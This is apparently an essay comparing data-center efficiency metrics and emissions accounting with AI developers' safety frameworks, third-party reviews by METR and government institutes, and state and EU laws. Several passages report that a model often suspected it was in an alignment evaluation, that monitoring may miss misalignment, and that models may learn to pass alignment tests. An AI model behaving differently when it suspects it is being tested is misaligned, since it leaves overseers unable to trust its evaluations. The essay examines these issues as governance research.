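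Anthropic adopted this wording on 8 July. In August it published a risk report on its models as of 15 July, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

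On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration makes the threshold easier to cross, and it allowed Anthropic to act before the evidence was complete. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only those pages would have missed the news.

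### If a competitor moves first

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of AI development, and the careful one loses the chance to study the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

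OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said it would announce any such change publicly and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind doesn't go as far in the passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, but says its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organizations provide similar protection.

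The argument is strongest when a competitor has already created the danger. If anyone can download a model that gives dangerous biological advice, blocking the same advice in a second model does less good. But it still does some good, and companies can use the argument too freely. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Suppose three companies each promise to be no more dangerous than the most dangerous of the others. If one drops a safeguard, the other two may drop it as well, and all three will have kept their promises.

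Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. If the company decides that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and explain what it did to warn the public. When the argument about competitors plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report.

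The policy also contains commitments that work in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. These commitments are substantive, but Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether they apply, so they may never take effect in a close race among secretive companies.

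### Learning from experience or moving the line

The case that Anthropic changed its policy in 2024 because of what it had learned is fairly strong. Nobody had run a policy like this before, and a company that kept every rule from 2023 would now be running some poor tests. Anthropic also tightened some rules and gave specific reasons for most of its changes. Most importantly, in November it declared that it had crossed the AI research threshold instead of redefining it again.

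Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that its framework makes it do so, because its chief executive calls the company's recent actions "voluntary and unilateral" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

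The timing of several other changes fits the less flattering reading. Anthropic relaxed its insider rule days before the rule mattered, and it dropped the entry-level research threshold soon after finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it. The change to the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 came while models were getting better at biology. Zvi worries in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. The timing doesn't prove a motive. A company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so honest corrections would tend to come at the same times.

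The reason for the 2026 rewrite doesn't fit either reading well. Anthropic decided that it could no longer promise its old safeguards without regard to what its competitors did. It didn't claim to have discovered that those safeguards were unnecessary.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion raises the same problem with a whole risk category. In April 2025, the company stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Zvi, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing. A year later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements. That framework includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", so the company now has a category similar to persuasion in one framework but not in the other.

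Zvi's view of both companies lies between the two readings. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed even when it is technically below. On this view, the thresholds guide sensible people but don't bind them, and the public has to trust the company's judgment just when releasing the model would be most profitable.

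Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes both, but readers still can't see what the company knew when it made a change. It would help to know when staff first saw a new model's test results and when they began to redraft the threshold. If the redraft began before the results came in, it would be hard to argue that the company changed the threshold because of them.

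When a company revises a threshold, the most useful evidence would be whether a model crosses the old version and whether it crosses the new one. If the model is below both, the revision made no difference to it. If it crosses only the old one, readers know that the revision decided the outcome and can judge the company's stated reason accordingly. Microsoft didn't provide this kind of comparison when it stopped counting some renewable certificates, because it didn't recalculate earlier years. An AI company could provide it more easily, since it would only need to apply last year's definition to test results it already has.

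## What independent checking adds

Readers usually have to take a company's word for its test results and meter readings unless an outsider has checked them. But "independently checked" can mean different things, depending on which of four questions the checker asked about a reported figure.

| Question | A PUE of 1.20 | A model "below the threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the arithmetic right? | Does 12 million kWh divided by 10 million give 1.20? | Do 38 correct answers out of 60 make 63%? |
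| Did the company follow its stated method? | Did it read the meters where and when it says it did? | Did it test the version of the model that it names? |
| Was the method suitable? | Can PUE show which of two sites wastes less electricity? | Can written questions show whether a model could help make a weapon? |
| Is the conclusion true? | Does this site waste little electricity? | Would the model really be of little help? |

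Assurance is an outside party's opinion on whether a reported figure follows stated criteria. It covers whether the arithmetic is right and the stated method was followed, but not whether the method was a good one. An assurance provider should catch an operator that advertises a winter reading as its annual PUE, but would not object to an operator that lowered its annual PUE by evaporating scarce groundwater.

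### The Green Grid's four classes

The Green Grid's 2012 white paper on PUE sorted published results into four classes. A result was "unrecognized" if the operator left out details the reporting rules required, such as where the meters were, and "reported" if the operator included them. For a "registered" result, the operator also had to submit its data to The Green Grid, and a "certified" result needed an outside check. The Green Grid would not comment on unrecognized or reported results. An operator could therefore invent a number, write "L1,YM" beside it to show the metering level and frequency, and still have a "reported" PUE.

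Certification does not appear to have caught on. About three years later, Computer Weekly wrote that operators did not need to have a PUE verified before publishing it, and that nobody could tell whether an operator was bluffing. The people it interviewed said certification might come later, once PUE had become an international standard. Andre Rouyer of The Green Grid pointed out that a standard would not be a certification, only a reference for certifiers.

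Customers who see a data center's PUE in an advertisement need an outside check on the figure, but an operator who uses PUE only to track its own site, as Bitterlin recommends, has little need for one because it has no reason to deceive itself.

### What an accountant's review covers

Corporate emissions figures get more checking. The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche reviewed the first section of Microsoft's environmental data for fiscal 2025, which includes Scope 2 emissions by both the location-based and market-based methods. The firm gave "limited assurance" in its report, dated 9 July 2026.

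Accountants distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance, which requires a fuller examination. Suppose a company adds up 1,000 electricity bills. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would test enough of the bills, and of the system that collects them, to state that the total is right in all important respects. For limited assurance, the accountant might ask how staff add up the bills, look for unusual changes since last year and check a small selection. The accountant would then report only whether anything seemed wrong.

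Deloitte describes its work in much the same way. For a selection of the information, it tested the arithmetic, compared figures with underlying records or observed how Microsoft collected the data. It concluded that it was "not aware of any material modifications" that Microsoft needed to make. It also warned that this work gave substantially less assurance than an examination would have.

A fuller examination would make an undetected error less likely, but the accountant would still use the same criteria, which Microsoft's management selected or wrote. Management selected the Greenhouse Gas Protocol for total emissions and wrote its own formula for the claim of 100% renewable electricity. The review therefore supports the claim that Microsoft applied its formula correctly, but not the formula itself. Deloitte also expressly excluded progress against goals from its review.

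The reviewed section contains two totals for the same year, and both can be free of errors because they use different methods. Microsoft's emissions were 21.1 million tonnes under the Protocol and 20.3 million under a version that uses management's criteria for three categories. Most of the difference comes from the electricity that customers use to run Xbox consoles and Surface devices. By Microsoft's own method, those emissions were 1.85 million tonnes before it subtracted renewable electricity and 0.83 million afterwards.

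A reviewed figure can also mislead someone who compares it with the previous year's. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) states that Deloitte reviewed specified information in the first section of that year's data too, and Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) puts emissions by scope in that section. Market-based Scope 2 emissions rose about tenfold between the two years, mostly because Microsoft stopped using certain certificates. An accountant could properly accept both years' figures, because the Protocol allowed Microsoft either to count those certificates or to leave them out. In its report, Deloitte warns readers in general terms that the amounts might have been materially different if management had chosen "different but acceptable measurement methods".

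The review still makes it harder for a company to leave out a data center or invent a meter reading, and people can't sensibly argue about certificates without correct figures for the electricity use behind them. It also covers the location-based figure, so a reader who knows to look for it gets a second checked number.

### METR's review of a safety argument

The accountant's approach doesn't transfer easily to AI safety, because a developer's most important claims are often arguments instead of figures. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has thought of enough of the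 ways things could go wrong. Several claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". With little arithmetic and no agreed method, a checker has to judge whether the reasoning is good and whether the conclusion is true.

METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material omitted from the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

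Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, contributed less to that judgment. Limited capability is only a temporary reason to consider a model safe, because the next model may be able to carry out a complicated plan that this one couldn't.

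Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On this point, the extra access changed the result, since someone who read only the public report would have been more reassured.

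METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, which is more useful to know than a simple pass. An accountant who reports only whether a figure needs correcting could not have told readers this. METR had been harsher in May, when it found that the argument about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, and METR published an updated review that took the planned changes into account, alongside the original review and a list of the differences. A checker who can reject an argument may therefore also improve the disclosure.

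But METR's agreement doesn't amount to assurance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, as METR's own doubts about detecting a higher risk suggest, a review like this is an informed opinion that another careful expert might dispute.

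### Access, time and the right to publish

Such an opinion depends on what the company lets the checker see. METR had less access for the October review than it had received before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft, internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. In March 2026, METR saw passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another sabotage report and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

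Testing a model before release is a different job and is usually rushed. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it didn't have enough hard tasks to find one. It still concluded, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

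For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, along with background information on earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. It could therefore check whether Anthropic's evidence supported a conclusion, but it could not repeat most of the measurements itself.

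In mid-October, Anthropic considerably widened METR's access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff got company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

However, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since details of how a company gets its models to do research would be valuable to a competitor. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had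 several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge which one is right.

| METR's work | Evidence it used | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Could review and edit it; METR signed off on the final version |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
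| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

Among these three cases, readers could see the least of the checker's evidence in the case where the checker saw the most. As an important protection, the November terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also used its freedom to disagree when it reviewed the AI research threshold.

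Government institutes also test models before release. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet under voluntary agreements and published a report. A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, and it can publish under its own name instead of contributing a paragraph to the developer's system card. But without a legal right to test, it needs the developer's cooperation to get an unreleased model, and the developer's timetable limits how long it can test if it wants results before release.

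More time and better access wouldn't solve every problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behavior in those tests weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it has no such suspicion. That doubt would remain even if AISI ran the tests perfectly and reported them in full.

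### Who pays the checker

In most industries, companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of changing this arrangement.

Their experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain heavily polluting plants must have an auditor measure their pollution every year. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of the measurements. This happened under rules that were strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors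 who filed false reports could lose their certification.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. They changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
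- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported readings fell just below it. Pollution varies from day to day, so a repeat reading would differ even if the auditor was honest, but honest differences would not favor the plant so consistently. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of 80%.

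Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under the two systems, the improvement remained. The same auditors reported more truthfully once they had better reasons to, so the old system's main problem wasn't that it attracted dishonest people. The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

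The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that paying auditors from a central pool probably wouldn't have been enough on its own, because a plant could still bribe an auditor whose readings nobody repeated. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Deloitte works for Microsoft, the company it reviews, as is normal in accounting. There is no evidence that Deloitte was lenient, and a large accounting firm has professional rules to follow and a reputation to lose. But the auditors in the Gujarat experiment were also certified and had rules to follow, which is a reason not to treat a certificate and a code of ethics as proof of independence.

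METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic couldn't reward a favorable result with a fee. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

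Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges's objection is a strong one to relying on METR to stop a dangerous release, but a weaker one to relying on it for information, because METR has published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic. However, readers can't know what METR would have published if it had not risked losing access.

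AI developers could adopt some of the Gujarat reforms more easily than others. Random assignment would achieve little while only a handful of organizations can do this work. Repeating a sample of the developer's tests is more practical and has already happened on a small scale. For example, SecureBio itself ran its virology test on GPT-6 Astra and got a score close to OpenAI's. Such repeats can expose a false or careless score, but they can't show whether the test was a good measure of danger.

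## When law adopts measures that companies defined

METR can examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic lets it. A legislature doesn't need a company's permission. It can require companies to publish a measure, specify how they calculate it, or set a limit on it. For example, a law could require a railway to publish its punctuality, count any train more than five minutes late at any station as late, or fine the railway if punctuality falls below 85%.

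Each step is weak without the others. If the law requires publication but doesn't specify how to calculate the figures, the railway can time its trains at whichever points make them look most punctual. If the law sets a limit but allows the figures to stay secret, passengers have to trust the regulator to enforce it.

### PUE in European law

In 2016, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 30134-2, which made The Green Grid's PUE ratio a formal standard with three categories for where operators place their meters. The standard isn't legally binding by itself, but legislators can cite it, or its European counterpart EN 50600-4-2, instead of writing their own definition.

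The EU wrote company-defined measures into law with *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must send their figures to a European database every year. The regulation closes several of the loopholes that operators had used. The figures must cover a full calendar year, total energy must include backup generators and fuel for cooling, and operators must keep a record of their meters and the meters' locations for ten years.

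For computing energy, however, the regulation uses Category 1, which puts the meter at the uninterruptible power supply and gives the lowest PUE of the three categories. The choice is defensible because many operators have no meters closer to the servers, and crude figures that everyone calculates the same way are easier to compare than a mix of crude and precise ones.

The regulation also adopts an annual measure of renewable electricity. Operators add up their on-site generation, power purchase agreements and guarantees of origin (Europe's version of renewable energy certificates), then divide by their total energy use. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* gives a weighted average of 0.87 for reporting sites. The title overstates the result, because the measure counts a year's purchases rather than the power the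 sites ran on.

### Who kept single sites secret

About 770 data centers had reported by April 2026, or 36% of those that should have, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If the unreliable data were spread evenly, the EU had reliable figures for about 29% of eligible sites two years after adopting the regulation.

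The public can see only national and EU-wide totals and averages from the database. Article 5 of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner traced this clause to early 2024, when Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording. The Commission's first draft had provided for publishing the data in aggregated form, but the companies also wanted to rule out freedom of information requests. The final text included their article almost word for word.

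DigitalEurope said it was concerned that "competitors and NGOs" could request the data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*. A competitor might learn something useful from a site's energy use, but the underlying EU directive already protects trade secrets. Kristina Irion, a specialist in information law, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Ten legal scholars thought the blanket clause could breach EU transparency rules. *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers* (Pollet, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause in May 2026.

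The Commission answered that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Sources told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission also feared operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. Nearly two-thirds of eligible operators failed to report even with the confidentiality clause, though reporting might have been worse without it.

The clause applies only to the database. The directive separately requires national governments to make operators publish information about their own sites, apart from trade secrets. EUDCA, the data center operators' trade association, notes that the directive allows publication for single sites, while the regulation provides only for aggregates. Microsoft has since begun to publish water and power figures for individual locations, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*. This makes it harder to argue that such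 figures are always too sensitive to release. The Commission also plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centers, covering a few of the indicators they report.

### Germany's limit on PUE

Germany has taken the third step. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets maximum PUEs, which the government now wants to relax. The table compares the act with the bill that the cabinet adopted in June, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026).

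| | 2023 act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites opened before July 2026: limit from July 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| The same sites: limit from July 2030 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Sites opened from July 2026 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Time a new site has to reach its limit | 2 years | 4 years |
| Renewable electricity must match all consumption | From 2027 | From 2030 |

For a site with a steady computing load of 1,000 kW, a limit of 1.6 instead of 1.5 allows another 100 kW of overhead, or 876 MWh a year.

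An earlier draft would have weakened the rule more by judging new sites on their design PUE instead of their measured PUE. Some operators had long advertised design figures as if they were results, and the draft would have let operators use those figures to comply with the law. The cabinet dropped this change, which AlgorithmWatch (2026) had urged the government to reverse.

Operators still have a reasonable complaint about measured figures. *Data centre update*, an analysis by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, points out that operators often don't control how efficient their customers' servers are or how heavily customers use them. Suppose a new building has a fixed overhead of 200 kW and room for 1,000 kW of computing. Its PUE is 1.2 when full, which meets the limit, but 1.4 when half full, which doesn't. Giving operators four years to find customers is a more sensible answer to this problem than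 accepting a design figure that nobody has to confirm.

The limit can also penalize a real saving. In the earlier example, new servers cut a site's power use by a third but raised its PUE to 1.67. Under the bill, the site would be legal in 2027 with its old servers but illegal with the new ones. Running the computer rooms warmer would remain legal, even though it increased power use in that example. A PUE limit works better on buildings with wasteful cooling than on operators who are already improving their servers.

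Many data centers are wasteful. Burtscher (2026), a critic of the bill, reports in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* that about a third of the sites in Germany's new public register already meet future PUE requirements and that another third are above 1.5. The limits are therefore achievable, but they would still force some operators to act.

But only 319 sites appear in the register by name, and 166 more reported anonymously. Burtscher compares the 319 with an estimated 2,000 sites that must report. This comparison probably understates compliance, because the estimate counts sites with a connection of more than 100 kW, while the act's duties begin at 300 kW. Still, the operators who chose to be named are probably not the worst, so the true share above 1.5 may be higher than a third. The bill would also require an operator's consent before officials could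 publish a single site's figures.

Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the bill as a partial correction of impractical rules but wanted it to go further. Burtscher expected parliament to pass it in November. The European Commission is preparing a rating scheme and minimum performance standards, which DIGITALEUROPE (2026) calls premature.

### How the Greenhouse Gas Protocol gained legal force

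The GHG Protocol entered law in a similar way, but only as far as the second step. It describes its standards as underpinning "a growing body of mandatory climate disclosure". Three sets of rules show how this works.

California's SB 253, a 2023 law, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions "in conformance with" the Protocol's standards and guidance. The EU's 2023 sustainability reporting standards direct companies to the Protocol and require both the location-based and the market-based Scope 2 figures. IFRS S2, the climate standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board, calls for the Protocol's 2004 corporate standard unless a regulator or stock exchange requires another method. IFRS S2 has legal force only where a country adopts it.

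IFRS S2 requires companies to report the Protocol's location-based Scope 2 figure, but not its market-based one. They must also provide any information about their contracts that readers need to understand the figure. A company with Microsoft's electricity use in fiscal 2025 would report 12.03 million tonnes and describe its purchases. Under the EU standards, it would also report a market-based figure of 2.71 million tonnes. Lawmakers can therefore adopt a voluntary method without adopting the figure that makes companies look best.

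Adoption also gives the Protocol's own disputes legal consequences. The California law doesn't specify an edition, so if the Protocol's board adopts hourly matching, it may change what thousands of companies must legally report. If the board keeps annual matching, that method keeps its legal force. The state's air regulator may choose a different standard, but only from 2033. IFRS S2 cites a dated edition, which protects companies from surprise changes but could leave the law outdated if the Protocol improves. In the Protocol's consultation, some respondents already warned that its proposed location-based rules might conflict with existing mandatory ones.

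### California's SB 53

AI laws have mostly stayed at the first step. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

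The law lists the topics a framework has to cover, such as how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The company decides what to write about each topic. The law doesn't set a threshold or require a particular test, and no official has to approve the framework.

One of the topics is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, become the accepted consensus, a voluntary document could gain legal weight, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol did. It would have less weight than the Protocol, because a company only has to describe its approach to such practices.

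A company breaks the law if it fails to publish a compliant framework, doesn't follow the one it has published, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

This makes companies' promises legally binding. If a company put a testing schedule in its SB 53 framework and finished a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did under its voluntary policy, the delay could be a violation.

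Companies may change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The law doesn't require advance notice, or require the new version to be as strict as the old one. On a plain reading, a company could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model that would have crossed the old one on 10 March, and publish the new wording on 30 March. It would still have to publish a report on the model at release, and a misleading account of its framework in that report could itself be a violation. Anthropic's own policy requires earlier publication, by the day a change takes effect.

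A company can also keep the framework it publishes to comply with a law separate from its better-known safety policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. To tell whether a broken promise is illegal, readers therefore have to check which document contained it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, versus 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

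The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This limit was vague, but a court could have applied it whatever the developer had written in its framework. The governor and legislature removed it when they agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

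Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could catch a company that skipped a promised step, but a weak framework would pass if auditors checked only whether the company followed it.

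### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers less freedom. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it after comments from AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act requires every developer of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do.

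Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can't drop a risk just because it no longer meets the company's own criteria. This rule probably explains why OpenAI has a manipulation category in the framework it wrote for legal purposes but stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary one.

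Each company still defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. If it changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

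The public may see less than in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. But the Commission can do more than California's attorney general, who can enforce a framework but has no power under SB 53 to reject it as too weak. The Commission can conclude that a developer's measures don't satisfy the AI Act, even if the developer did everything it promised. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

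| Law or code | Who receives the information | How companies calculate or test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center regulation | Officials; the public sees averages | European PUE standard, Category 1 | None yet |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | Officials and, with exceptions, the public | European PUE standard | Maximum PUE set by law |
| California SB 253 | The public | Greenhouse Gas Protocol | None |
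| California SB 53 | The public, with redactions | Company chooses | Company's own |
| New York RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Company chooses | Company's own |
| Illinois SB 315 | As above, with annual audits from 2028 | Company chooses | Company's own |
| EU code of practice | Mainly the AI Office | General requirements, no common score | Company's own, open to challenge by the Commission |

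### Enforceable promises and cautious wording

The best argument for laws like SB 53 is that they penalize companies that don't do what they promised. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a complaint about misleading consumers. A specific duty with a named enforcer is a considerable improvement, and it also applies to companies that would never have written a framework voluntarily.

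But the same duty makes precise promises riskier. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model until three outside experts have tested it for two weeks, and another writes that it "may consider" outside testing "as appropriate". If both release a model after two days of testing by one expert, only the first has broken the law. Its lawyers will probably suggest the second developer's wording next time. Stelling and colleagues found phrases of this kind throughout the frameworks of 2025, before any of these state laws took effect, so the laws didn't create the habit, but they give companies another reason to keep it.

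Legislators could remove that advantage by setting the tests and thresholds themselves, but a measure written into law can become outdated, as the EU and German experience with PUE shows. Germany is setting limits for 2030 on a ratio that Belady, who first presented it, thinks has outlived its usefulness. AI tests go out of date much faster. If a law in early 2025 had set a limit on the easier version of the virology test, a regulator would have missed the improvement from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

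A legislature can leave such details to an agency, which can update them without a new law. The EU used this approach for data centers, and it could work for AI tests too. But Microsoft and DigitalEurope obtained the confidentiality clause at this stage, in a technical regulation that few people outside the industry were following.

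## How far the comparison carries

The argument from data centers to AI safety has four premises:

1. Companies help to shape the measures by which others judge them.
2. Rewards follow the published figure.
3. Improving the figure is sometimes cheaper than improving the thing it stands for.
4. Outsiders can't see that thing directly.

If all four hold, the figure and the thing will tend to drift apart.

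Some of these premises matter more than others. If outsiders could see the thing being measured, they would reward that instead of the figure. If improving the figure were always as hard as making a real improvement, companies would gain nothing by gaming it. A company's influence over the measure is less essential, because British banks found ways around a money supply measure that the Bank of England had picked. But influence helps a company preserve the easier ways to improve its figure, as the opponents of hourly matching have done so far.

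The conclusion describes only a tendency, because a company may decline an easy way to improve its reported numbers. Google, for example, could have advertised a lower PUE under a looser reading of the rules but chose not to.

### Testing the premises

| | PUE | Renewable certificates | AI safety disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over the measure | An industry consortium defined it | Companies help fund and govern the Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Developers choose most tests and write the thresholds |
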